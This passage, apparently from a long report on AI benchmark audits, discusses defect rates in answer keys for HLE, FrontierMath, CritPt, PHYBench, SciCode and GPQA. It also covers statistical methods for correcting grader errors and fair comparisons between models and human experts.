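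The problem or final answer changed in 624 questions, or 25% of the benchmark. Another 546 were revised only in the worked solution, which graders don't use, so the total of 1,170 revised questions (47%) overstates how many were wrong. If every uncertain question also turned out to be defective, the 25% would rise to just over 52%.

An answer that reviewers change may still have been defensible. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question asks for the expected acceptance rate if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the hardware can give slightly different numbers in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is the mathematical result, but someone who runs such systems could defend the original.

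After the revisions, seven models scored about 30 to 40 points higher on the 572 changed text-only questions. This evidence for the revisions is partly circular, because AI models also helped to find and repair the errors. But the seven models still answered only 43% to 52% of these questions correctly, so the reviewers can't simply have replaced the old answers with whatever most models said.

| Audit | Questions covered | What counted as a defect | Share |
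|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagree with the answer | 18%, or 25% if one expert is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The problem or answer needed changing | 25%, with 28% uncertain |
| Ansari and colleagues | Text-only physics | A question the model failed was defective | At least 43% |

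The audits covered different subjects and used different standards, so their results needn't match. Biology is the closest comparison. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage in *HLE-Verified*, about 35% to 40% had wrong answers. If those subjects passed the first stage as often as the benchmark as a whole, 26% to 30% of all the answers in them were wrong, close to FutureHouse's estimate.

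In physics, the choice of labels may explain much of the difference. Zhai and colleagues could confirm the problem as valid for only about a third of the physics questions that failed the first stage, and they marked most of the others uncertain. The Yale reviewers had no "uncertain" label. They could skip questions outside their field, but a reviewer who doubted whether a question was complete still had to choose one of three labels, and would probably choose "benchmark error". An audit can avoid this by adding an "uncertain" label and calculating the score with and without the uncertain questions.

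### FrontierMath: many more errors on a second look

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, written and checked by mathematicians, that typically take a researcher several hours each to solve. The first version had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* reports early estimates of a 7% to 10% error rate.

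In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* described most of these flags as probably valid, and Epoch AI promised a thorough human review. The corrected version followed in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
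|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest problems were slightly less likely to contain an error, but their errors were more difficult to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers.

The early estimates were probably low because reviewers missed errors in the problems they checked. An unlucky sample can't plausibly explain them. If 42% of the problems had errors, a random sample of just 25 would include two or fewer faulty ones only about once in 5,000 tries. If the early and late figures count the same kind of error, the first checks found only about one error in five.

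A likely reason is the work each problem requires. A mathematician reading a solution can accept a plausible but wrong step, and solving all 350 problems again by hand would take many months. By 2026 AI models could attempt every problem repeatedly, so mathematicians could concentrate on those where the models' answers differed from the reference. The final count also exceeded the first batch of AI flags by about 30 problems, so stopping at those flags would have left many errors uncorrected.

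In software engineering, too, expert checking doesn't guarantee a clean benchmark. Ansari and colleagues note that later audits found more defects in benchmarks that experts had already curated. A defect rate from a single review, minus any false alarms, is therefore best read as the share of items with defects that this kind of review can find.

### CritPt and the defects that two audits miss

Like the Yale team, Anthropic has revised CritPt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an internal version, CritPT-Corrected. Experts corrected 31 of the benchmark's 71 problem statements (44%) after they were flagged as underspecified, ambiguous or containing typos. The Yale reviewers found defects in 21 of 56 challenges (38%). The two counts aren't quite equivalent, since a typo may not affect the answer.

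Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. This is similar to the high scores in the Yale audit, but the model, question set and judge were different. Anthropic also has an interest in a high score for its own model, and used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge. The system card doesn't say whether the reference solutions came from CritPt's creators or from the experts who made the corrections. The result therefore doesn't show whether the Yale references or the official ones are wrong where they differ.

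When two audits cover the same questions, the overlap between the defects they find gives an estimate of how many both missed, which neither audit's defect rate provides. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count how many marked fish appear in a second.

Suppose one audit finds 40 defects and another finds 50, with 25 in common. The second audit found 25 of the first one's 40, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all the other defects, its 50 are 62.5% of the total, so the total is 80. Together the audits found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65, so about 15 remain undetected.

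If two audits find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. The estimate is too low if both audits tend to find the same easy defects, and too high if either list contains many false alarms, because two audits seldom raise the same false alarm. Someone should therefore confirm the reported defects before calculating the total.

The published totals for CritPt don't show how far the two reviews agree. The Yale team left out 15 of the 71 challenges, so at least 16 of the 31 that Anthropic corrected were among the 56 that the Yale reviewers saw. The two lists could share all 21 of the Yale defects or none of them. In the first case, the Yale reviewers found nothing that Anthropic's experts had missed. In the second, each group missed every defect that the other found in those 56 challenges. The system card doesn't identify the 31 problems, so outsiders can't tell which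 case is closer to the truth. Releasing the problem numbers would show the overlap without revealing any answers.

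## Calculating a corrected score

Once the labels are settled, an auditor can calculate the model's corrected score in three ways, which can give quite different results from the same labels.

Suppose a grader accepts a model's answers to 60 of 100 questions, and experts review the other 40. They find 20 grader errors, 12 defective questions and 8 model errors.

| Correction | Corrected score | Main assumption |
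|---|---|---|
| Change the 20 wrong verdicts and keep every question | 80/100 = 80% | The model deserves no credit on the defective questions |
| Change the verdicts and remove the 12 defective questions | 80/88 = 91% | The model would do as well on the removed questions as on the others |
| Change the verdicts, repair the 12 questions and run the model again (here it solves 9 of them) | 89/100 = 89% | The repairs don't change the difficulty, and the new references are right |

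Changing only the verdicts requires no new runs, but the resulting score is usually too low. In this example, a model that made no mistakes would still lose 12 points. Removing the flawed questions avoids this penalty but may leave an easier benchmark. Repairing them and rerunning the model adds some chance variation, because the model may do better or worse on the unchanged questions the second time.

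All three results also assume that the 60 accepted answers were correct.

### When experts have reviewed only a sample

If the experts reviewed random samples of the accepted and rejected answers, the auditor can scale up what they found. In the sampling example given earlier, the grader accepted 60% of the answers. Experts found grader errors in 40% of the sampled rejections and no mistakes in the sampled accepted answers. If all the questions are sound, the corrected score is

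0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 40% = 76%.

Sampling error in the rejections gives a range of 73% to 79% for the corrected score. Any false positives that the sample missed could lower the score by up to another 3 points.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is closely related to this calculation. It starts from the grader's score on all the answers and adds the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the grader's on a random sample. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they predict the experts' verdicts poorly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for right-or-wrong verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as scaling up each group, and that no other standard method is more precise.

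These methods need more than a few expert labels. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 expert-labelled items before it reports statistics for a judge. One reason is an earlier finding that, with very few labels, PPI can do worse than using the human labels alone.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Sometimes experts have labeled only other answers, such as those from an earlier test of the same grader on other models. The auditor can't reuse the 40% from such a test, because the share of rejected answers that are correct depends on how accurate the model is. At a recall of 0.9, that share ranged from 9% to 91% in the opening section's table. The recall R and the false-positive rate F are more likely to stay the same across models, because each describes how the grader treats one kind of answer, correct or incorrect.

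The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses R and F to correct the score. It is the score equation, q = Rp + F(1 − p), solved for the true accuracy p:

p = (q − F)/(R − F).

Suppose the measured score is q = 0.47, and the grader has R = 0.80 and F = 0.02. Then

p = (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.45/0.78 = 0.58.

As a check, if 577 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader accepts 80% of those (about 462) and 2% of the 423 wrong ones (about 8), so it accepts 470 in total.

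*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if R is greater than F, meaning that the grader does better than random guessing. The formula can also give impossible results. With the same grader and a measured score of 0.90, p would be 1.13, which suggests that the estimate of R is too low for these answers.

R and F are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty widens the interval around p. If experts estimated R from m₁ correct answers and F from m₀ wrong ones, and the grader scored n answers, the standard error of p is approximately

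√[q(1 − q)/n + p²R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (R − F).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives this formula, with minor adjustments for small samples. The table below applies the unadjusted formula to the example, with n = 1,000 and m₀ = 100.

| Correct answers used to estimate R | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|
| 25 | 45% to 70% |
| 100 | 51% to 65% |
| 400 | 53% to 63% |
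| R and F known exactly | 54% to 62% |

Grading more answers automatically would barely reduce the uncertainty in the top row, because nearly all of it comes from R. Expert labels are more useful here on correct answers than on wrong ones, because R is further from 1 than F is from 0.

Dividing by R − F also magnifies every error when the grader is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot responses, with two judges whose R − F was between 0.14 and 0.46. With 40 to 50 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

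With a judge that poor, it may be better to ignore its verdicts and estimate accuracy from the expert labels alone. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a judge that is equally reliable on correct and wrong answers can improve on an estimate from the same number of expert labels only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges the paper tested on chatbot preferences was good enough.

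If experts can only give ranges for R and F, the formula still gives a range for p. For example, if R is between 0.7 and 0.9 and F is between 0 and 0.05, a measured score of 0.47 means a true accuracy between 49% and 67%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes this approach with panels of language models.

### One grader, different error rates

The Rogan–Gladen estimator depends on R and F being the same for the answers the experts labelled and the answers being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they differed between two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (R − F was 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

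| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, one R and F for both models | −33.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate R and F | −0.2 points (interval −64 to +53) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points |
| True difference | +4.8 points |

Using one shared R and F made the comparison far worse than applying no correction, and the resulting 95% interval was entirely below zero. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead.

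On physics benchmarks, a grader's false-negative rate can differ between models. PHYBench's grader evidently rejected far more of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct answers than of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and Huang and colleagues found that grader recall falls as the models being graded get stronger. Experts should therefore label some answers from every model in the comparison.

Recall can also vary between questions, and attempts at the same question tend to fail together. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting it examined. The standard error formula treats all answers as independent, so its intervals are too narrow for mean@4.

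A bootstrap that resamples whole questions avoids this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same idea when GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs from peer reviews into similar and not similar. On a labelled set of 164 pairs, the model had a recall (R) of 61/70 and a false-positive rate (F) of 3/94. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values of R and F each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval.

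### What raised the Yale scores

The Yale team's published before-and-after scores combine the effects of a new judge, fewer questions and new runs, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed. The audit runs have a label for every rejection, which makes it possible to calculate each contribution separately. The table below shows the score after reversing the grader errors, and then after also removing the defective questions.

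| Benchmark | Accepted by the original grader | Grader errors reversed | Defective questions also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 44/100 (44%) | 84/100 (84%) | 84/87 (97%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 26/100 (26%) | 74/100 (74%) | 74/74 (100%) |
| UGPhysics | 78/100 (78%) | 81/100 (81%) | 81/82 (99%) |
| HLE-Physics | 104/202 (51%) | 108/202 (53%) | 108/116 (93%) |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the gain comes from correct answers that the grader rejected. On HLE-Physics, reversing grader errors adds only 2 points, while removing questions adds 40. The first two benchmarks therefore provide strong evidence that graders underrate models, but HLE-Physics provides hardly any, because most of its gain depends on the experts' judgment that 86 questions were defective.

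The split depends partly on the order of the steps. If the auditor removes the defective PRISM-Physics questions first, that step adds 9 points instead of 26, and reversing the grader errors adds 65 instead of 48. On HLE-Physics the order makes little difference.

On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, the model got credit for a problem if any one of up to five attempts was accepted, so these percentages aren't mean@4 scores. This is one reason the 93% for HLE-Physics is higher than the published corrected mean@4 of 78.7%.

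### The bias from removing only failed questions

The reviewers in these four audits saw only rejected answers, so every question they removed had been marked wrong. Removing questions could therefore only raise the score.

When reviewers see only the questions a model got wrong, their mistakes also inflate its corrected score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 sound questions correctly, and reviewers wrongly call 10% of the questions they see defective. If they see all 1,000, they remove about 80 that the model got right and 20 that it got wrong, and the score stays at 80% (720 of 900). If they see only the 200 wrong answers, they remove 20 of those, and the score rises to 81.6% (800 of 980). With a 30% error rate, it would rise to 85.1%.

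The bias could be large on HLE-Physics, because the reviewers removed 86 of 202 questions. Counting all 86 as failures gives 108 of 202, or 53%. Counting them all as successes gives 194 of 202, or 96%. The 93% on the retained set is close to the top of this range, because leaving questions out amounts to assuming the model would solve 93% of them, or 80 of 86.

The ranges are narrower on the other benchmarks: 84% to 97% on PHYBench, 81% to 99% on UGPhysics and 74% to 100% on PRISM-Physics. All the ranges depend on the reviewers' labels and the accepted answers being correct.

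Ansari and colleagues reply that for many of the removed questions, the model's solution was correct and the reference was wrong, as in the star question. This is a good reason to think that the true figure is well above 53%, but they don't say how many of the 86 this applies to. If the number were 50, the lower limit would rise to 158 of 202, or 78%. Publishing the number would be the easiest way to narrow the range, though it wouldn't settle the underspecified questions, which have no single right answer until someone repairs them.

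Results on two sets of repaired questions suggest different corrected scores. GPT-5.6-Sol solved nearly all the repaired CMT-Benchmark questions at least once in four attempts. If it did that well on the 86, its score would be near the top of the range. But when Zhai and colleagues revised questions across *Humanity's Last Exam*, seven earlier models solved only about half of the revised questions. Solving half of the 86 would bring GPT-5.6-Sol's score to 151 of 202, or 75%. It is stronger than those models, so 75% is probably too low.

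A benchmark with many wrong reference answers may need only a small score correction. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Among the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label in the official answers. Yet when the study scored models against the objects that human annotators had found in each image, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2).

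### SciCode-Verified

Repairing the questions and rerunning the models largely avoids this uncertainty. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for SciCode, a benchmark of research problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem has several steps. For each step, the model writes a Python function, and tests compare its output with stored reference values.

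A SciCode problem counts as solved only if every step passes, so one false negative fails the whole problem. If a problem has five steps, the tests accept 90% of correct steps, and errors are independent, the tests accept only 59% of entirely correct solutions.

The audit covered all 65 test problems, whether or not any model had solved them. It went as follows:

1. A domain expert ran each reference solution against its own tests, derived the expected results again and looked for missing information in the question.
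2. The expert made the smallest repair that would fix each defect and recorded the reason.
3. A second expert tried to reproduce the defect and to refute the repair. If the repair didn't hold up, the team redid it.
4. Before each release, a program checked that every recorded change was in the files and that every change in the files had a record.

They found 263 defects. One left a problem with no unique answer, and the team dropped that problem. The other 262 included 192 that could cause the tests to reject correct code, 8 that made the tests too lenient, and 62 that did neither. Spotting 150 of the 192 took specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics.

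The most common scientific defect was that the reference values depended on a convention that the question didn't state. Other tests required a particular sequence of random numbers, or agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, which ordinary computer rounding can prevent. Software caused false negatives too. One problem failed at every step in an older set-up because a plotting library was missing, so the team ran each answer in two set-ups and accepted a pass in either.

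Hu and colleagues then tested twelve models on the original and repaired versions of the same 64 problems.

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Steps solved, range over twelve models | 45% to 60% | 84% to 98% |
| Whole problems solved, range over twelve models | 9% to 27% | 69% to 92% |

The repairs also changed the models' ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most whole problems on the original version but came sixth on the repaired one.

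To separate the effect of better grading from that of better questions, the team ran the corrected tests on code the models had written for the original questions. GPT-5.5 had originally passed 160 of 287 steps. Its score rose to 200 with the corrected tests, and to 273 in a new run on the repaired questions. For the four models with complete data, corrected grading alone accounted for 20% to 35% of the total gain. The true share is somewhat higher, because 16 steps now required a different function format that the old code couldn't match. The rest of the gain comes from clearer questions and chance differences between runs, which the team didn't separate.

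The team dropped only one problem, so removing it adds almost no uncertainty to the score. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 59 of the 64 repaired problems. Counting the dropped problem as a failure gives 91%, and counting it as a success gives 92%. The corresponding range on HLE-Physics is 43 points.

The audit has other weaknesses. Every reviewer was a co-author. The second expert checked the first one's repairs instead of labelling the problems independently, so the audit has no measure of agreement between them. Most scores come from a single run. The count of eight lenient tests may be too low, since a test that accepts wrong code is harder to notice than one that rejects a reference solution.

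The repaired problems are still demanding, even though added conventions could make a problem easier as well as clearer. When the team withheld the background notes that experts had written for each step, GPT-5.5's score on whole problems fell from 90.6% to 65.6%.

### What to report with a corrected score

Fiedler gives a checklist for scores that rely on a language-model judge. Adapted to re-grading audits, with the removal of questions added, it comes to this:

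- **The two scores.** Give the original and corrected scores with the number of questions, the number of attempts and the measure, such as mean@4. Say whether the model, its tools or the grader changed in between.
- **The corrections.** Count the verdicts changed, questions removed and questions repaired, and show the score after each step.
- **The answers reviewed.** Say how the auditor chose them. If nobody checked the accepted answers, say that the score assumes F = 0.
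- **The removed questions.** Give the score with all of them counted as failures and with all of them counted as successes.
- **The estimator.** If experts reviewed only a sample, name the method and give R, F and the number of labels behind each. Say whether the labels came from the same model's answers.
- **The interval.** State whether it includes the uncertainty in R and F as well as the choice of questions. If R − F is small or differs between models, make a weaker claim.
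- **The reviewers.** Report how often they agreed, and publish the labels and repairs.

For the HLE-Physics audit run, a short version might read:

GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions. The judge accepted an answer to 104 of them (51%), and nobody reviewed those accepted answers. Correcting four wrongly rejected answers raises the total to 108 (53%). Reviewers removed 86 questions as defective, all of which the model had failed, so it solved 108 of the remaining 116 (93%). On the full set, its score is 53% if the removed questions count as failures and 96% if they count as successes.

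## What corrected scores do to the gap between models and experts

On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the Yale audit. The human score on the same benchmark, 61.9%, still comes from the original questions and grader, and nobody has corrected it yet. Measuring the gap between models and experts requires correcting both scores.

### What a fair comparison needs

Models and experts should be scored on the same questions. If an audit removes defective questions from the models' scores but leaves them in the experts', the experts still lose points for the benchmark's mistakes.

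Both sides also need the same grader, but even that isn't enough, because a grader can have a different recall for each. If it accepts no wrong answers, the measured gap between experts (E) and a model (M) is

q_E − q_M = R_E p_E − R_M p_M,

where p is true accuracy and R is recall. Suppose the experts get 75% of questions right and the model gets 90%, but the grader accepts 85% of the experts' correct answers and only 40% of the model's. The scores are then 64% and 36%. The model is really 15 points ahead but appears to be 28 points behind. This could happen if people simplify their formulas in the usual textbook way, or if someone tidies up their handwriting while typing it in.

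Models and experts should also have comparable time, tools and numbers of attempts. For instance, a model's pass@4 should be compared with the best of an expert's four tries rather than with a single try.

The choice of experts can affect the gap more than correcting the scores does. On GPQA, the graduate-level multiple-choice science benchmark, specialists in the relevant field scored 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

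### The students who took PHYBench

PHYBench's human score comes from 81 physics students at Peking University, 50 of them gold medallists in the Chinese Physics Olympiad. They are very good at this kind of problem but aren't working physicists. Each student received eight problems. Qiu and colleagues obtained 559 valid answer sheets for problems in the released dataset and scored them for accuracy and partial credit, as they did for the models. The students averaged 61.9% for accuracy and 70.4 for partial credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 36.9% for accuracy.

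The students also helped choose the questions. Qiu and colleagues started with 757 problems and kept 500 after the students tried them and reported any that were unclear or had more than one solution. This is a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it probably also raised the students' average. Reviewers had earlier used model responses to spot misleading wording, so models had some influence on the questions too.

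The students' 61.9% covers the full benchmark, graded by PHYBench's own program, while GPT-5.6-Sol's 90.2% covers 87 retained questions, graded by a language-model judge. The 28-point difference is therefore not a sound measure of the model's lead. Correction would raise the students' score too. The Yale reviewers found 13 defective questions among 100. If the whole benchmark has the same share, and the students got no credit on those questions, their accuracy on the sound ones was 61.9/0.87, or 71%. Crediting any correct formulas that the program rejected would raise it further.

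PHYBench's grading program probably accepted the students' correct formulas much more often than GPT-5.6-Sol's. On the same assumptions, it must have accepted at least 71% of the students' correct formulas, because at a lower rate they couldn't have scored 61.9% even by solving every sound question. It accepted only about a third of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct formulas, since it accepted 26.5% of the model's answers to the 100 questions and the corrected score suggests that about 78% were right.

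This casts doubt on the gap that Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025. The same calculation gives a recall of about 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. If the program had the same recall for Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, correcting for it would raise that model's score from 36.9% to about 62%, which matches the students' uncorrected score. That is a guess, since the recall comes from a different model's answers, and some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were certainly real. Qiu and colleagues looked for the first mistake in models' responses to 50 problems, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first mistakes were equations that didn't follow from the physics.

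Having the Yale judge grade the students' answer sheets for the 87 retained questions could settle much of this. There are about 97 such sheets if they are spread evenly over the benchmark. The score would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, which is still narrow enough to tell 70% from 90%.

Of the six physics benchmarks, only PHYBench appears to have a published human score. On the other five (UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics, HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt), a reader can compare a model only with a perfect score, and no single physicist would come close to that on the research-level ones. For example, a specialist in magnetism might solve the Kitaev problem but not know how to start the one about laser-trapped particles.

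### GPQA and the 74% ceiling

GPQA's expert score comes from specialists who answered each other's questions. They chose the author's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the other cases, the specialist later recognised their own mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

One argument from 2024 is that this 74% is a ceiling on meaningful scores. If qualified people disagree with the official answer on 26% of the questions, even after setting aside the mistakes they admit, then up to 26% of the questions may be ambiguous or wrong. A higher score means that a model knows more science until it reaches 74%, above which the model may be gaining points by predicting the question writers' mistakes. The true ceiling may be higher, because experts also make mistakes on sound questions without noticing.

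A solver can also get the official answer to a flawed question by ordinary reasoning. Qiu and colleagues reprint a GPQA question about noise acting on a quantum state ρ. The operators in the question turn ρ into

(1 − 3p/4)ρ + (p/4)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ),

where X, Y and Z are the Pauli matrices and p is the strength of the noise. None of the four options matches this. The official answer is

(1 − p)ρ + (p/3)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ),

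which is the same formula with p defined differently. It is also the only option that is linear in ρ and keeps the total probability at 1, so a careful solver can find it by elimination.

The 74% applies to all the questions collected for GPQA, but most model scores today are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198. A question generally qualified for Diamond only if both experts who checked it chose the official answer and most of the non-experts didn't. A defective question could therefore get in only if both experts happened to match a bad key.

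A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose 26% of the original questions were defective, and each expert had a one-in-four chance of guessing the keyed answer to those. Both experts would then match the key on one defective question in 16. Experts averaged 65% overall, so they must have got about 79% of the sound questions right, and both would be right on about 62% of those. Only about 3% of the questions that passed would then be defective, which puts the ceiling near 97%. The ceiling would be lower if experts often shared the question author's misconceptions.

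*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points to a similar figure. Its statistical screen flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. On these, weaker models seem to guess while stronger ones choose the same wrong option. The study counts all six as false alarms because it assumes Diamond's answers are correct and the wrong options are cleverly written. But a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. If all six keys were wrong, the ceiling would be about 96%.

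GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and leading models have scored above 90% since late 2025, well past 74%. Their scores on Diamond are still meaningful, but at this level a difference of two or three points between models could come from a handful of bad questions. It is also unfair to compare their 90% with the experts' 65%, which includes all the questions that Diamond's filter removed. A fair baseline on Diamond needs new experts, since the original ones got its questions right almost by definition.

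A badly run test can also make a model score below the experts. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro at first scored 82 out of 198 on Diamond, or 41%. The test had cut off responses at 2,048 tokens, and 103 of them ended without a readable answer. Of the other 95, 82 were correct, or 86%. The researchers then reran the unanswered questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

### Judges that misgrade people

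Automated graders can be unfair to people as well. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 solutions that students had written in high-school mathematics exams, and had language models write another 224 solutions to the same problems while posing as students. Human experts marked both sets using the same step-by-step marking schemes. Four language models then marked them too, and the paper counted a failure whenever a model's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points.

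| Judge | Failures on model-written solutions | Failures on students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work. Unclear marking schemes can't be the main reason, because when a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the two human marks never differed by two points. Mao and colleagues found that the students' mistakes were more varied than the models' and harder for a language model to predict. Changing the writing style of the solutions didn't close the gap.

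Gemini 3 Pro's 64 failures in grading the students' work were not all false negatives. Of these, 46 were of kinds where it tended to be too generous, such as giving credit for steps that followed from a miscalculation. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layouts. A judge like this could therefore put a human baseline too high or too low.

Such errors are less likely in final-answer grading, because the judge doesn't have to follow the working. Even so, anyone who uses a judge to compare people with models should have experts re-grade a sample of the people's answers as well as the models'.

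### How correction changes the order of the models

A claim that the best model is close to expert level depends on which model is best, and correcting the scores can change the ranking. On PHYBench, the Yale correction moved GPT-5.6-Sol from last of the three models to first, nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 15 points to 33 in the corrected runs. Some of this growth may come from the tools that only GPT-5.6-Sol had in those runs.

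Ansari and colleagues also tested three models with downloadable weights on the expert-written benchmarks:

| Model | HLE-Physics | CMT-Benchmark | CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 47.0 → 72.8 | 61.5 → 84.2 | 23.4 → 66.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8 → 51.1 | 45.0 → 60.7 | 15.4 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3 → 38.8 | 27.5 → 54.6 | 5.4 → 28.2 |

Before correction, Kimi K3 was level with GPT-5.6-Sol on HLE-Physics and half a point ahead on CMT-Benchmark. After correction, it was 6 points behind on HLE-Physics and 3 points behind on CMT-Benchmark.

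On HLE-Physics, the gaps between models widened mostly because the audit removed 86 of the 202 questions. If no model had been earning credit on those questions, removing them multiplies every score, and every gap between two scores, by 202/116, or 1.74. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Qwen3.8-27B grew from 23.0 points to 39.9, a factor of 1.73. The old scores had averaged in many questions on which a better model had no advantage, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the models' abilities moved further apart.

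The table also shows that correction doesn't make these benchmarks easy. Qwen3.8-27B, which had no tools, still failed 61% of its attempts at the retained HLE-Physics questions.

### TheoPhysEval: when the model disputes the answer key

Audits usually begin with experts who doubt a grader. In autumn 2026, one began with a model that disputed the experts' own solutions.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many adapt a calculation from a recent paper, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. To avoid matching formulas, the team gave values for the quantities in each problem and graded the resulting numbers.

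OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on the problems with web search and code. In a post on X quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist who helped lead the project, put Astra's first score in the "late eighties". According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the team then gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra answered that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

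The team went back to the experts, who found subtle mistakes in their own calculations. As the experts revised their answers, Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin told Kagan-Kans that one of the faulty answers was his. No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The problem uses some of its terms loosely.

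A first score of 88% would be 44 out of 50, so the experts probably corrected about five answers. If so, they had been wrong on about 10% of their own problems, even with their own notes and code. A flawless model would have scored only about 90% against the original key, while the experts would have scored 100% by definition. When the reference is one expert's answer, the score measures agreement with that expert and can't show that a model is better than the expert.

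The experts used Astra's objections to see where to look, but they decided each case by finding a specific mistake in their own work. Tabarrok therefore goes a bit too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts.

Rechecking only the questions where the model objects can raise its score but never lower it, which is the same bias as removing only failed questions. If Astra and an expert relied on the same faulty published formula, Astra was marked correct and nobody had a reason to check. Karch now has Astra check about one of his old papers a day, and says it has "something to say" about nearly every one.

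To test for shared mistakes, a second expert could solve some of the other 44 problems without seeing either answer. Solving ten would take up to ten days. Even if the expert confirmed all ten answers, as many as ten of the 44 could still be wrong.

The team also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and accepted answers in every convention the tested models had used. This is fair to those models, but a later model or human solver using another reasonable convention would still be marked wrong.

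The 98% comes from a single run on 50 problems, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 90% to nearly 100%. Without web search, Astra solved 46 of the 50.

Even the low end of that interval is far above what official CritPt scores suggested. Chandra and colleagues judged their problems to be more advanced, on average, than CritPt's. Yet according to *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), an essay by a co-author of the Yale audit, Astra did no better on CritPt than GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 32%. CritPt's official runs were done without tools, but even allowing for that, the gap is further evidence that the benchmark's original materials or grader were at fault.

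### Answering questions and doing research

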